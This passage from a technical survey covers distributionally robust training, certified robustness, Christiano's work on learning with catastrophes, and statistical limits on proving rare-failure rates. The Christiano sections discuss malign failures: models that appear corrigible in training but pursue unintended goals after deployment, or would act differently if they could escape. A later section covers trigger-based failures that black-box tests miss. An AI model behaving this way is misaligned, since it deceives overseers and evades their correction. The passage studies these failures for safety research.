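The groups can start out equal in size and still become unequal. In one example, the model has to pick a single number, half of the users want −1 and the other half want 1, and the loss is the squared distance. Minimizing the average loss gives 0, so every user has a loss of 1. Now suppose that a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays and that one group gains a few extra users by chance. The model's choice moves slightly toward that group's number, so more of its members stay. Close to balance, the difference in size grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, in every round. The smaller group's share eventually shrinks toward zero. If the loss is the absolute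 distance instead, the model picks the larger group's number as soon as that group has one more user.

Their remedy is the chi-squared version of DRO, with the radius (1/α_min − 1)² from the previous section, where α_min is the share of the smallest group the developers want to protect. This gives a single upper bound on the average loss of every group at least that large, whoever belongs to it.

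The same bound can stop the feedback loop. If it keeps a group's loss low enough in one round, and the group makes up more than α_min of the new users, enough members stay to keep the group's share of all users above α_min. The same radius then bounds the group's loss in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the loss is hard to verify in practice, so they tested the method by simulation and with human users.

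In the simulation, 1,000 new users join each of two groups in every round, and users leave at a rate equal to a linear classifier's error rate on their group. One boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone classifies the other correctly only half the time. With ordinary training, accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO set for α_min = 0.2, it stayed at about 80%. Accuracy on the minority was still 75% when it made up only 1% of the data.

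The human study used an autocomplete keyboard. Hashimoto and colleagues started with 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained five simple language models with each method, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Then they recruited 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

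The researchers fed these answers into their model of users joining and leaving. In its projections, DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority. This left the minority more satisfied than the majority. Comments from the participants suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture. The ratings came from real people, but the rounds of retraining were simulated. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so someone who typed tweets in African-American English did not necessarily speak it.

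### The bound for very small groups

The radius grows quickly as the protected group gets smaller. It is (10 − 1)² = 81 for a tenth of users and about 10¹² for one user in a million. The bound stops being informative on any realistic data set long before the group gets that small.

The reason is that a sample of n examples limits how extreme a reweighting can be. The most extreme choice puts all the probability on one example, whose weight is then n while the others are zero. The chi-squared divergence of that choice, without the factor ½, is

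[(n − 1)² + (n − 1)] / n = n − 1

Once the radius reaches n − 1, the opponent can always put all the weight on the single worst example. The bound then means only that no group's average loss on the training data exceeds the largest loss in that data, which is true of every model. As the previous section showed, the smaller radius 1/α − 1 would also be enough for any group below half the population. The bound would still become trivial with that radius, but at a smaller α.

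| Smallest protected share | Radius (1/α − 1)² | Largest sample for which only the worst example counts | The same limit with radius 1/α − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81 | 82 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,801 | 9,802 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998,001 | 998,002 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 10¹² | about 10¹² | 1 million |

With 366,361 tweets, the original radius reaches this point for any group smaller than about 0.17% of users. Developers can still minimize the largest loss, but a single mislabeled example may then determine the result.

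Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that DRO is vulnerable to outliers, because it gives more weight to the badly fitting examples that classical robust statistics discards. An attacker can add high-loss examples that look just like a neglected minority, and noisy data loosen the bound considerably. They left open whether an algorithm can protect unknown groups and resist bad data at the same time. They also call their method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss group that DRO finds may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

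For yes-or-no failures, there is a tighter bound than the one from the chi-squared ball. A group's failures are a subset of all failures, so if the overall failure rate is p, a group that accounts for a share α of uses has a failure rate of at most p/α. If a system fails in 0.1% of all uses, a group that accounts for a tenth of them has a failure rate of at most 1%, whereas the ball with radius 81 gives a bound of 28.5%. For a group that accounts for one use in a million, p/α drops below 1 only when the system fails less than once in a million uses overall. Protecting every group of that size without knowing what they are is therefore as hard as making failures that rare overall.

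Both bounds also refer to the true distribution, but a group this small may be missing from the training data. A million independent examples have a 37% chance of containing no member of a one-in-a-million group. If the group is missing, developers cannot learn anything about it by reweighting the examples.

### A certificate for nearby inputs

Changing the inputs is one way to reach cases that the data do not contain, and Sinha and colleagues did so with a Wasserstein penalty. Their funding came from a Toyota-backed center at Stanford, the National Science Foundation and several fellowships, not from Open Philanthropy, though they thank Steinhardt for feedback.

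Their algorithm alters each training example, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, before updating the network on it. In their experiments, each alteration took 15 steps of gradient ascent. The search for the worst alteration is sure to have a single peak if γ is larger than the maximum rate at which the loss's gradient changes with the picture, because the penalty's curvature then outweighs any curvature in the loss.

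The method also produces a certificate, an upper bound that the developers can compute after training. With high probability, the following holds for every model, radius ρ and penalty γ at once:

worst expected loss within distance ρ of P ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ on the training data + ε_n

Here φ_γ is the loss after the best alteration, minus its penalty, and ε_n accounts for the training data being only a sample. In the previous section's example, the loss rises by 3 for every unit an input moves, and γ is 7.5, so φ_γ is 0.3 above the ordinary loss. Leaving out ε_n, the certificate for ρ = 0.04 bounds the rise in loss at 7.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is exactly the worst case. For ρ = 0.16 the bound is 1.5, while the true worst case is 1.2. The certificate is still valid away from the radius that matches γ, but it becomes looser.

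The certificate limits the average loss. If every error has a loss of at least 1, a certified expected loss of 0.01 still allows a failure rate of 1%. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would require ε_n below a millionth. Since ε_n shrinks like 1/√n, that would take about 10¹² examples even if its constant factor were only 1. Sinha and colleagues warn that ε_n may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot their certificates.

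They also offer a version for individual test examples, which needs no ε_n. For any test picture, φ_γ + γρ is an upper bound on the loss for each picture within squared distance ρ of it, provided the search has found the best alteration. The bound doesn't cover pictures far from everything in the test set.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, all the methods compared reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test pictures. At the chosen penalty, 98% of the training pictures met the single-peak condition. Halving the penalty raised the share that failed to more than 10% and made the method a heuristic like its competitors. The method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones.

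They also applied the method to reinforcement learning, training agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. To train the robust agent, the algorithm made the positions that followed each action less favorable. Under the original physics, the ordinary agent averaged 399.7 steps and the robust agent 400.0. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary agent lasted 150 steps and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, the figures were 190 and 399. The agents stored their estimates in a table with 30 possible angles and 15 possible speeds, so the experiment did not provide the test with deep networks that *Concrete Problems* had found missing.

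### Networks that fit all their training data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used large networks and found that the usual way of training them cancels most of the benefit of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Liang co-wrote the paper, and Open Philanthropy and the Toyota Research Institute funded it.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a network to minimize its loss on the worst possible mixture of groups that developers have labeled in the training data. That mixture always puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, so training minimizes that group's loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when examples from the group have high losses. It then scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. Training this way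 takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues chose datasets in which a network can learn a shortcut. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The other three groups have 184, 1,057 and 3,498 pictures, according to *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021). In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, which leaves 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training pictures.

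The table gives the accuracy on test images, in percent, of networks trained with the standard settings and with each of two methods that prevent a perfect fit to the training data.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
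| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With the standard settings, both kinds of training classify essentially every training picture correctly, including those in the rarest group. If every training loss is zero, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both zero, so ordinary training has already solved the DRO problem and the opponent has no losses left to emphasize. The failures appear only on new pictures, where the network does much worse on the rare group than it did in training. The same argument applies to CVaR and the chi-squared ball, which also only reweight the training losses, but not to a Wasserstein opponent, which can create new losses by altering the examples.

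The argument concerns the best achievable value of the objective. Many different networks can reach that value, and the training method may still affect which one results. This is probably why group DRO improved the Waterbirds result from 60.0% to 76.9% even with the standard settings. It made no difference on CelebA, and on a third task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, it raised the result only from 65.7% to 66.4%.

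Regularization, the general name for techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data, makes the two objectives produce different results again. One technique adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues made 1,000 times stronger than usual for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds. Another is to stop training early. The network can then no longer fit every training example, and ordinary training does poorly on the rare group because that group hardly affects the average. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group even on the training pictures, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

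Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds network, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the training loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the setting that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

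A simpler method, equal sampling, draws examples from each group equally often and gets much of the same improvement. After a wider search over settings, ordinary training reached 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, equal sampling 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. The CelebA figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On the sentence task, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. In theory, fixed weights can match DRO when the loss is convex, but for other losses such weights may not exist. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* supports the simpler approach on popular benchmarks of this kind.

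These are large gains against failures that were common within a known group. The best Waterbirds network still misclassified 8.6% of its worst group, 860 times the failure rate that 99.99% reliability would allow. The developers also had to identify the misleading feature beforehand and collect examples in which it did not match the usual label. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified, but they leave distribution shifts that such groups do not capture to future work.

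## Christiano's problem of learning with catastrophes, 2016 to 2018

Group DRO protects a group only if the training data contain examples of it. Paul Christiano wanted to train a system to avoid failures that appear nowhere in its data. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (May 2016), he wrote that machine learning typically cannot avoid catastrophes reliably without strong statistical assumptions. He then described a version of the problem that needs much weaker assumptions, because the learner can make queries about situations that have never happened.

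### Episodes, transcripts and an oracle

In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, a full record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. For a message filter, a transcript is one message and the filter's decision about it.

During training, the developers have an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, that can tell whether any given transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. In deployment, the agent cannot consult the oracle because an analyst would not have time to review every action.

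The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them. For example, if a pedestrian appears out of thin air a foot in front of a car and the car hits them, the oracle should not label the transcript catastrophic.

The method fails if even one transcript in deployment is catastrophic. The agent should also earn about as much reward as the best policy (rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. Christiano assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does.

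A human oracle is good enough only for weak systems, since a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI more capable than the system in training. The team would also need a way to oversee a system that may have information about its own actions that the team lacks, which he treats as a separate problem.

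### Hardening a learning algorithm

With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem has a simple solution. Christiano "hardens" an ordinary learning algorithm by running this procedure before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the resulting transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

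The procedure ends when a complete search finds no catastrophe. It must end eventually if the learning algorithm is competent, because such an algorithm needs only a limited number of bad examples to learn a policy without catastrophes. Step 2 runs at most as many times as the algorithm needs to learn the best such policy, plus the number of episodes. Competence matters because an algorithm that memorized each bad transcript separately would need as many examples as there are catastrophes.

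The search in step 1 is the difficult part. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible messages of 100 characters. Each extra character multiplies that number by 27. For an agent that acts over many steps, each extra observation also multiplies the possibilities.

Christiano's more practical version replaces the search with a game against a second learning system, the adversary. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary supplying the agent's observations. If the transcript of a game is catastrophic, it goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. Otherwise, the adversary gets a reward of −1. The agent moves on to a real episode after N games in a row without a catastrophe.

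This is adversarial training again, but the adversary can invent any input instead of slightly altering existing ones. The hope is that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Surviving N games is weak evidence for that unless the adversary is very good. An adversary that finds a failure in one game out of 1,000 will lose 100 games in a row about 90% of the time. Christiano claimed only that his model of catastrophes "avoids being obviously impossible". He saw serious problems with the method and didn't think it could work alone.

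### How this differs from a tail objective

CVaR measures nuisances and catastrophes on one scale of loss, whereas Christiano's oracle gives a yes-or-no answer that is separate from the reward. Hardening also doesn't need inputs from any particular distribution, while CVaR and the chi-squared ball reweight the data and a Wasserstein ball stays near them. It treats a message that nobody has ever sent exactly like one that arrives every day. The oracle still has to judge whether an input is plausible, but nobody has to estimate how often it will occur.

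Hardening also has a stricter target than CVaR. A very low failure rate is enough to make a system's CVaR look nearly perfect, but hardening continues as long as a single catastrophic transcript remains. In a discussion of *worst case thinking in AI alignment*, one commenter describes performance at a fixed quantile as a standard between the average case and the worst case. Engineers who run websites routinely measure this kind of performance, for example as the response time that 99% of requests beat.

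The main argument for tail objectives is that they are practical. Engineers can compute CVaR from the losses they already have, without an oracle and without assuming that a perfectly safe policy exists.

### What the oracle has to judge

The assumption that a safe policy exists is stronger than it looks. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Rohin Shah (2019) considers an oracle that judges only outcomes and an environment that can do anything a computer could simulate. Suppose the oracle counts any power failure at a hospital as a catastrophe. In some possible environment the power fails whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe and hardening never ends. To make the problem solvable, developers must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's actions too.

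Under *Learning with Catastrophes*, another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle does take actions into account and is supposed to flag a catastrophe only when the agent made a bad decision. Shah answered that he knew this and was asking how such an oracle would work in practice. It would presumably have to determine whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad, so an agent trained that way would avoid only foreseeable catastrophes. rmoehn suggested a reason to accept this weaker goal: an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort predicting and warding them off instead of doing its job.

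Shah thought the weaker goal sounded much like corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to help people stay informed and correct the system. He also wondered whether developers needed to train against catastrophes at all, since even a fairly limited corrigible agent would have enough knowledge to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the training might be necessary to make the agent corrigible. Without it, an agent could seem corrigible on the training data but pursue an unintended goal after deployment. Shah found this convincing. Christiano did not join the discussion.

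### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018 Christiano returned to the subject and narrowed it. He now called a failure benign if the system performs badly because it can't handle a new situation. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. By this definition, a car that hits a pedestrian because it misread the scene has failed benignly, however terrible the result.

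Christiano did not think developers could or needed to eliminate every benign failure. Such failures can still be dangerous when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can. He worried more about malign failures because they consistently work against human values, and he hoped they might be rare enough to eliminate.

The line between the two is not sharp. Suppose a system predicts what people want, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A small mistake in the prediction is an ordinary error, but the search may pick a strategy that scores well because of that mistake. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani had made a similar point in 2017 about searches that end up in the 1% of cases a model gets wrong.

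Christiano considered three methods: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He described himself as an outsider to all three. He expected each to work much better if the overseer was more intelligent than the model being trained. He hoped to build such an overseer by amplification, which combines a person with many copies of an AI system. He also thought that the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might be impossible.

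### Adversarial training and the failures it misses

An adversary may miss some failures however long it searches. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the adversary never found.

Christiano's suggestions all make the adversary's job easier. Developers could give it tools for examining the model's internals, or make the model's inputs easier to fake. They could also let it alter some of the model's internal computation directly, an idea that later work developed as *relaxed adversarial training*. They would then need to limit what it can alter, because an adversary that can change anything inside the model can always produce a catastrophe.

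Shah agreed that an adversary with enough extra information might find every important failure, but he doubted that developers could know it had done so. The adversary has to find every way the model can fail, because a single one it misses could cause a catastrophe.

### Verification and the need for a specification

Verification means proving that no input makes a system behave badly. One of Christiano's two examples was *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, in which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) computed a limit on what an attacker could achieve by changing each pixel of a picture by at most ε. In a linear classifier, the gap between the scores of two labels is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the attacker can change it by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the correct label leads every other by more than that, no such attack can succeed.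 For a network with one hidden layer, computing the exact limit is too slow, so they computed a somewhat higher one that still holds and trained the network to keep it low.

On handwritten digits, the trained network misclassified 4.2% of ordinary test pictures. The certificate guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise this above 35%. The strongest attack tested raised it to about 16%, so the true worst case lies between 16% and 35%. Adversarial training, in contrast, lowers the loss against whatever attack the developers use, and the worst possible loss may be much higher. The certificate was too loose to be useful for networks trained in other ways. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same researchers, introduced a method that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it in mind.

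The proof is possible because the researchers could write a formula requiring every picture within ε of a given picture to get the same label. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "this message won't lead to someone getting hurt" or "this plan doesn't undermine its operators". The certificate also covers only pictures close to ones whose labels people already know.

Christiano saw the complexity of the models and the lack of a specification as obstacles to verification. He thought the complexity might be manageable if developers trained models to be easy to verify, as the Stanford researchers had. For the specification, he suggested using a slow but reliable model of the overseer. Verification would carry its reliability over to a faster model, so the slow one would never have to run in deployment. But developers would first need a trustworthy model of the overseer, perhaps initially limited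 to a narrow range of questions. He also considered using a relaxed catastrophe-checker instead of a formal specification, but didn't think any of his suggestions was enough alone.

Shah thought the missing specification ruled out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. Most verification methods assume quick and unlimited access to the specification, but consulting this one would take a lot of resources. Christiano replied that a slower specification should only somewhat increase the resources needed for verification. Shah then argued that proving a worst-case guarantee would take far more queries than training the model. Christiano thought this need not hold if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard, since most of the effort would then go into learning the task. Shah accepted that the resources required were not a clear obstacle.

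### Transparency and code that runs in training

Developers could look inside the model for reasoning that would lead to bad behavior, instead of searching for inputs that trigger it. Christiano illustrates this with aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only test behavior, they may conclude that humans always solve the problems faithfully. By looking inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

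He thought this could work for malign failures because they require intelligence. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the model that does nothing on those data cannot become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use parts that are already active during training, although under other conditions. Developers could look for signs of it in the model's behavior on ordinary training examples, but they would still have to recognize those signs.

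Shah first took the argument to assume that models would not generalize well beyond their training data, an assumption he was not confident in. Christiano answered that his claim was only that the intelligent parts must do something during training. Shah reread the argument and agreed.

Christiano saw the main danger in acting on what transparency reveals. If developers keep training away the failures they understand, the remaining failures may be ones they can't understand. He advised developers who weren't confident in their methods to treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

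### Bandit learning with catastrophes

Mathematical results exist for a simpler version of the problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result only of the one it picked. *Online Learning 2*, a post that credits its idea to the researcher Jessica Taylor and cites Christiano's work, makes each arm a policy with a reward R(x) and a risk of catastrophe C(x) on each input x. The learner looks for the arm with the highest average value of

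R(x) − C(x)/τ

where τ is the amount of risk worth taking for one unit of reward. It may be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

Testing an arm on ordinary inputs would take on the order of 1/τ trials to show that it is safe enough. The learner instead draws test inputs from a guess about where the arm's catastrophes are. The guess must have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives each input at least 1/a of the probability that the input has among the arm's actual catastrophes, for some known number a. Suppose a filter fails on one message in a million and a is 100. Each test message then has at least a 1% chance of exposing a failure, so the chance that 500 tests expose none is below 1%. The learner corrects its estimates for the oversampling of dangerous inputs. The number of tests it needs depends on a but not on τ.

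The result requires the learner to know the distribution of inputs in deployment, a good enough guess for every arm, and at least one arm with no risk. Catastrophes during testing must also be harmless, for example because they happen in a simulation. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that these conditions are hard to meet, and that the last one fails if the system can escape its simulation.

A follow-up lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at every step. The learner decides each time whether to act or only to test its choice safely. The learner still needs one risk-free arm, and estimates of how often to test that are never too low and not much too high overall. Over T steps, the number of tests and the learner's total shortfall from the best arm both grow no faster than about T^(5/6), whatever τ is. At that rate, reducing the share of steps spent on tests by a factor of ten takes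 a million times as many steps. In practice, the risk-free arm is often to do nothing, which isn't safe for a car on a motorway.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask a mentor what to do during deployment, when Christiano's agent cannot consult its oracle. They also require more than a small average risk, because small risks add up over many steps. As the number of steps T grows, their learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps must approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

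They prove that this is impossible in general. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, any learner that asks rarely enough is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. It is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. The proof assumes throughout that advice carries over between similar situations, meaning that the added risk from using the mentor's advice for one input on another is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, the basic idea is to act alone when the situation is close to one the learner has already asked about, and to ask otherwise.

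The guarantee makes the learner nearly as safe as its mentor, so the learner will be careless if the mentor is. A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) addresses this case by letting the learner abstain from acting.

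## Why good average performance does not rule out rare failures

A low average loss limits how often catastrophes can happen, but the limit is too loose for systems that people use billions of times. Developers also have only a measured average, which can miss rare failures altogether. Training against catastrophes can therefore be necessary even when the average loss is low.

### What a low average guarantees

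Suppose that losses are never negative, that every catastrophe costs at least C, and that the true expected loss is at most ε. The probability p of a catastrophe then satisfies

p ≤ ε/C

If losses are never negative, a low average loss limits how often catastrophes can happen. Let ε be an upper bound on the average loss, p the probability of a catastrophe, and C the smallest loss a catastrophe causes. Catastrophes contribute at least p × C to the average, and the other losses can only add to that, so p × C cannot exceed ε (Markov's inequality).

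If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000 and the expected loss per use is 0.5, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in 2 million per use. That still allows an expected 500 catastrophes in a billion uses. Lowering this bound to one in 100 billion would require an expected loss of 0.00001, which ordinary mistakes alone will usually exceed. For example, if a nuisance with a loss of 1 happens in 1% of uses, the expected loss is at least 0.01, so the bound can't go below one in 100 million, even for a system that never causes a catastrophe.

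The inequality also fails if benefits can cancel losses. A system that brings a benefit of 3 per use and causes a loss of 1,000,000 once in a million uses still has an average net benefit of 2 per use. Christiano avoids this problem by scoring catastrophes separately from reward.

### What a sample leaves out

A catastrophe that costs 1,000,000 and has a probability of one in a million adds 1 to the true expected loss. The chance that 100,000 independent samples contain no such catastrophe is

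(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1)

or about 90%. The measured average then includes nothing at all for catastrophes. If the sample does contain one, it adds 1,000,000/100,000 = 10. The measured contribution is therefore either 0 or at least 10, and never close to the correct value of 1.

The usual error bars do not reveal this risk when the sample contains no catastrophe. Engineers calculate them from the spread of the losses in the sample, which then reflects only ordinary losses. If those losses have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated standard error is about 0.003. The true standard error in this example is about 3.2, because a single loss has a standard deviation of about 1,000 when catastrophes are included.

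Such a sample can also lead training to the wrong model. Suppose model X has an average ordinary loss of 0.5 plus this rare catastrophe, while model Y has an average loss of 0.6 and no catastrophes. Y's true expected loss is 0.6, against 1.5 for X. But X has the lower average loss on about nine samples in ten, so empirical risk minimization picks it. Reweighting the sample, as CVaR does, can't correct this.

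### How many clean trials a claim needs

When each trial either fails or doesn't, engineers can count failures without measuring how severe each one is. If each trial fails with a small probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on p at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99% confidence. If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

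Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would have had at most a 5% chance of happening (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

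Suppose developers want the chance of any failure in a billion uses to be below 1%. Then e^(−10⁹p) must be at least 0.99, so p can be at most about 10⁻¹¹. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim takes about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure, or 300 for every later use. At a tenth of a cent per trial, the test would cost $300 million. More generally, showing that the chance of any failure over N uses is below a small q takes about 3N/q trials without a failure, so the number of trials per use doesn't depend on the size of the deployment.

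A system that only just met the target would probably fail this test, because with p at exactly 10⁻¹¹ it would get through all the trials only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³, almost 30 times lower than the target.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning was common in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even this strict requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

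They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts from a particular mathematical version of complete ignorance, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. A 50% chance of 10⁹ more failure-free hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

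Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The average wait for its first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The wait is much shorter for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

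Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults during testing. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimate less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those left after repairs tend to cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

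*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate near that level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and roughly 96 people would die during the test.

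The 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet, and Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, calls it silly. He calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, they would cover the 275 million miles in about five months. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would probably consist of cars that customers already drive, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could demonstrate before release. Strigini, in the same exchange, agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that cars and conditions stay the same. He defends their calculation because a claim that lacks support even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

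Cheap computing has made very large tests more practical for some software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, which makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outcomes are trustworthy. The 3/n rule assumes that the judging procedure detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, n apparently clean trials support a weaker bound of 3/(d × n). Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common claim, among people who cite them, that their first paper set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence about it.

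### When the tests do not resemble use

The 3/n bound applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the distribution shifts but no input is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r × 3/n. Here r is the same cap on weights that defines CVaR. With r = 1,000, even 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure support an upper bound of only one failure in 100 million. If some inputs in use could never have appeared in the tests, no finite r exists and the bound does not apply.

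*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave safely unless the input contains a trigger. The trigger has probability a in testing and a higher probability b in use. It can be something as ordinary as snow, if developers test a car on data with very few snowy scenes and then sell it in a snowy region.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in 10 million test inputs but one in 100 uses, and always causes a failure. A million tests will miss it about 90% of the time. When they miss it, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 3 in a million, but the system fails in 1% of uses, more than 3,000 times as often.

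Better statistics cannot make up for the missing inputs. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the risk in use from m random test inputs, there is some model for which the expected error is at least

(b × L/4) × (1 − a)ᵐ

where L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. In the example L is 1, so the error is at least 0.23 percentage points, when the question is whether the risk is 0 or 1%.

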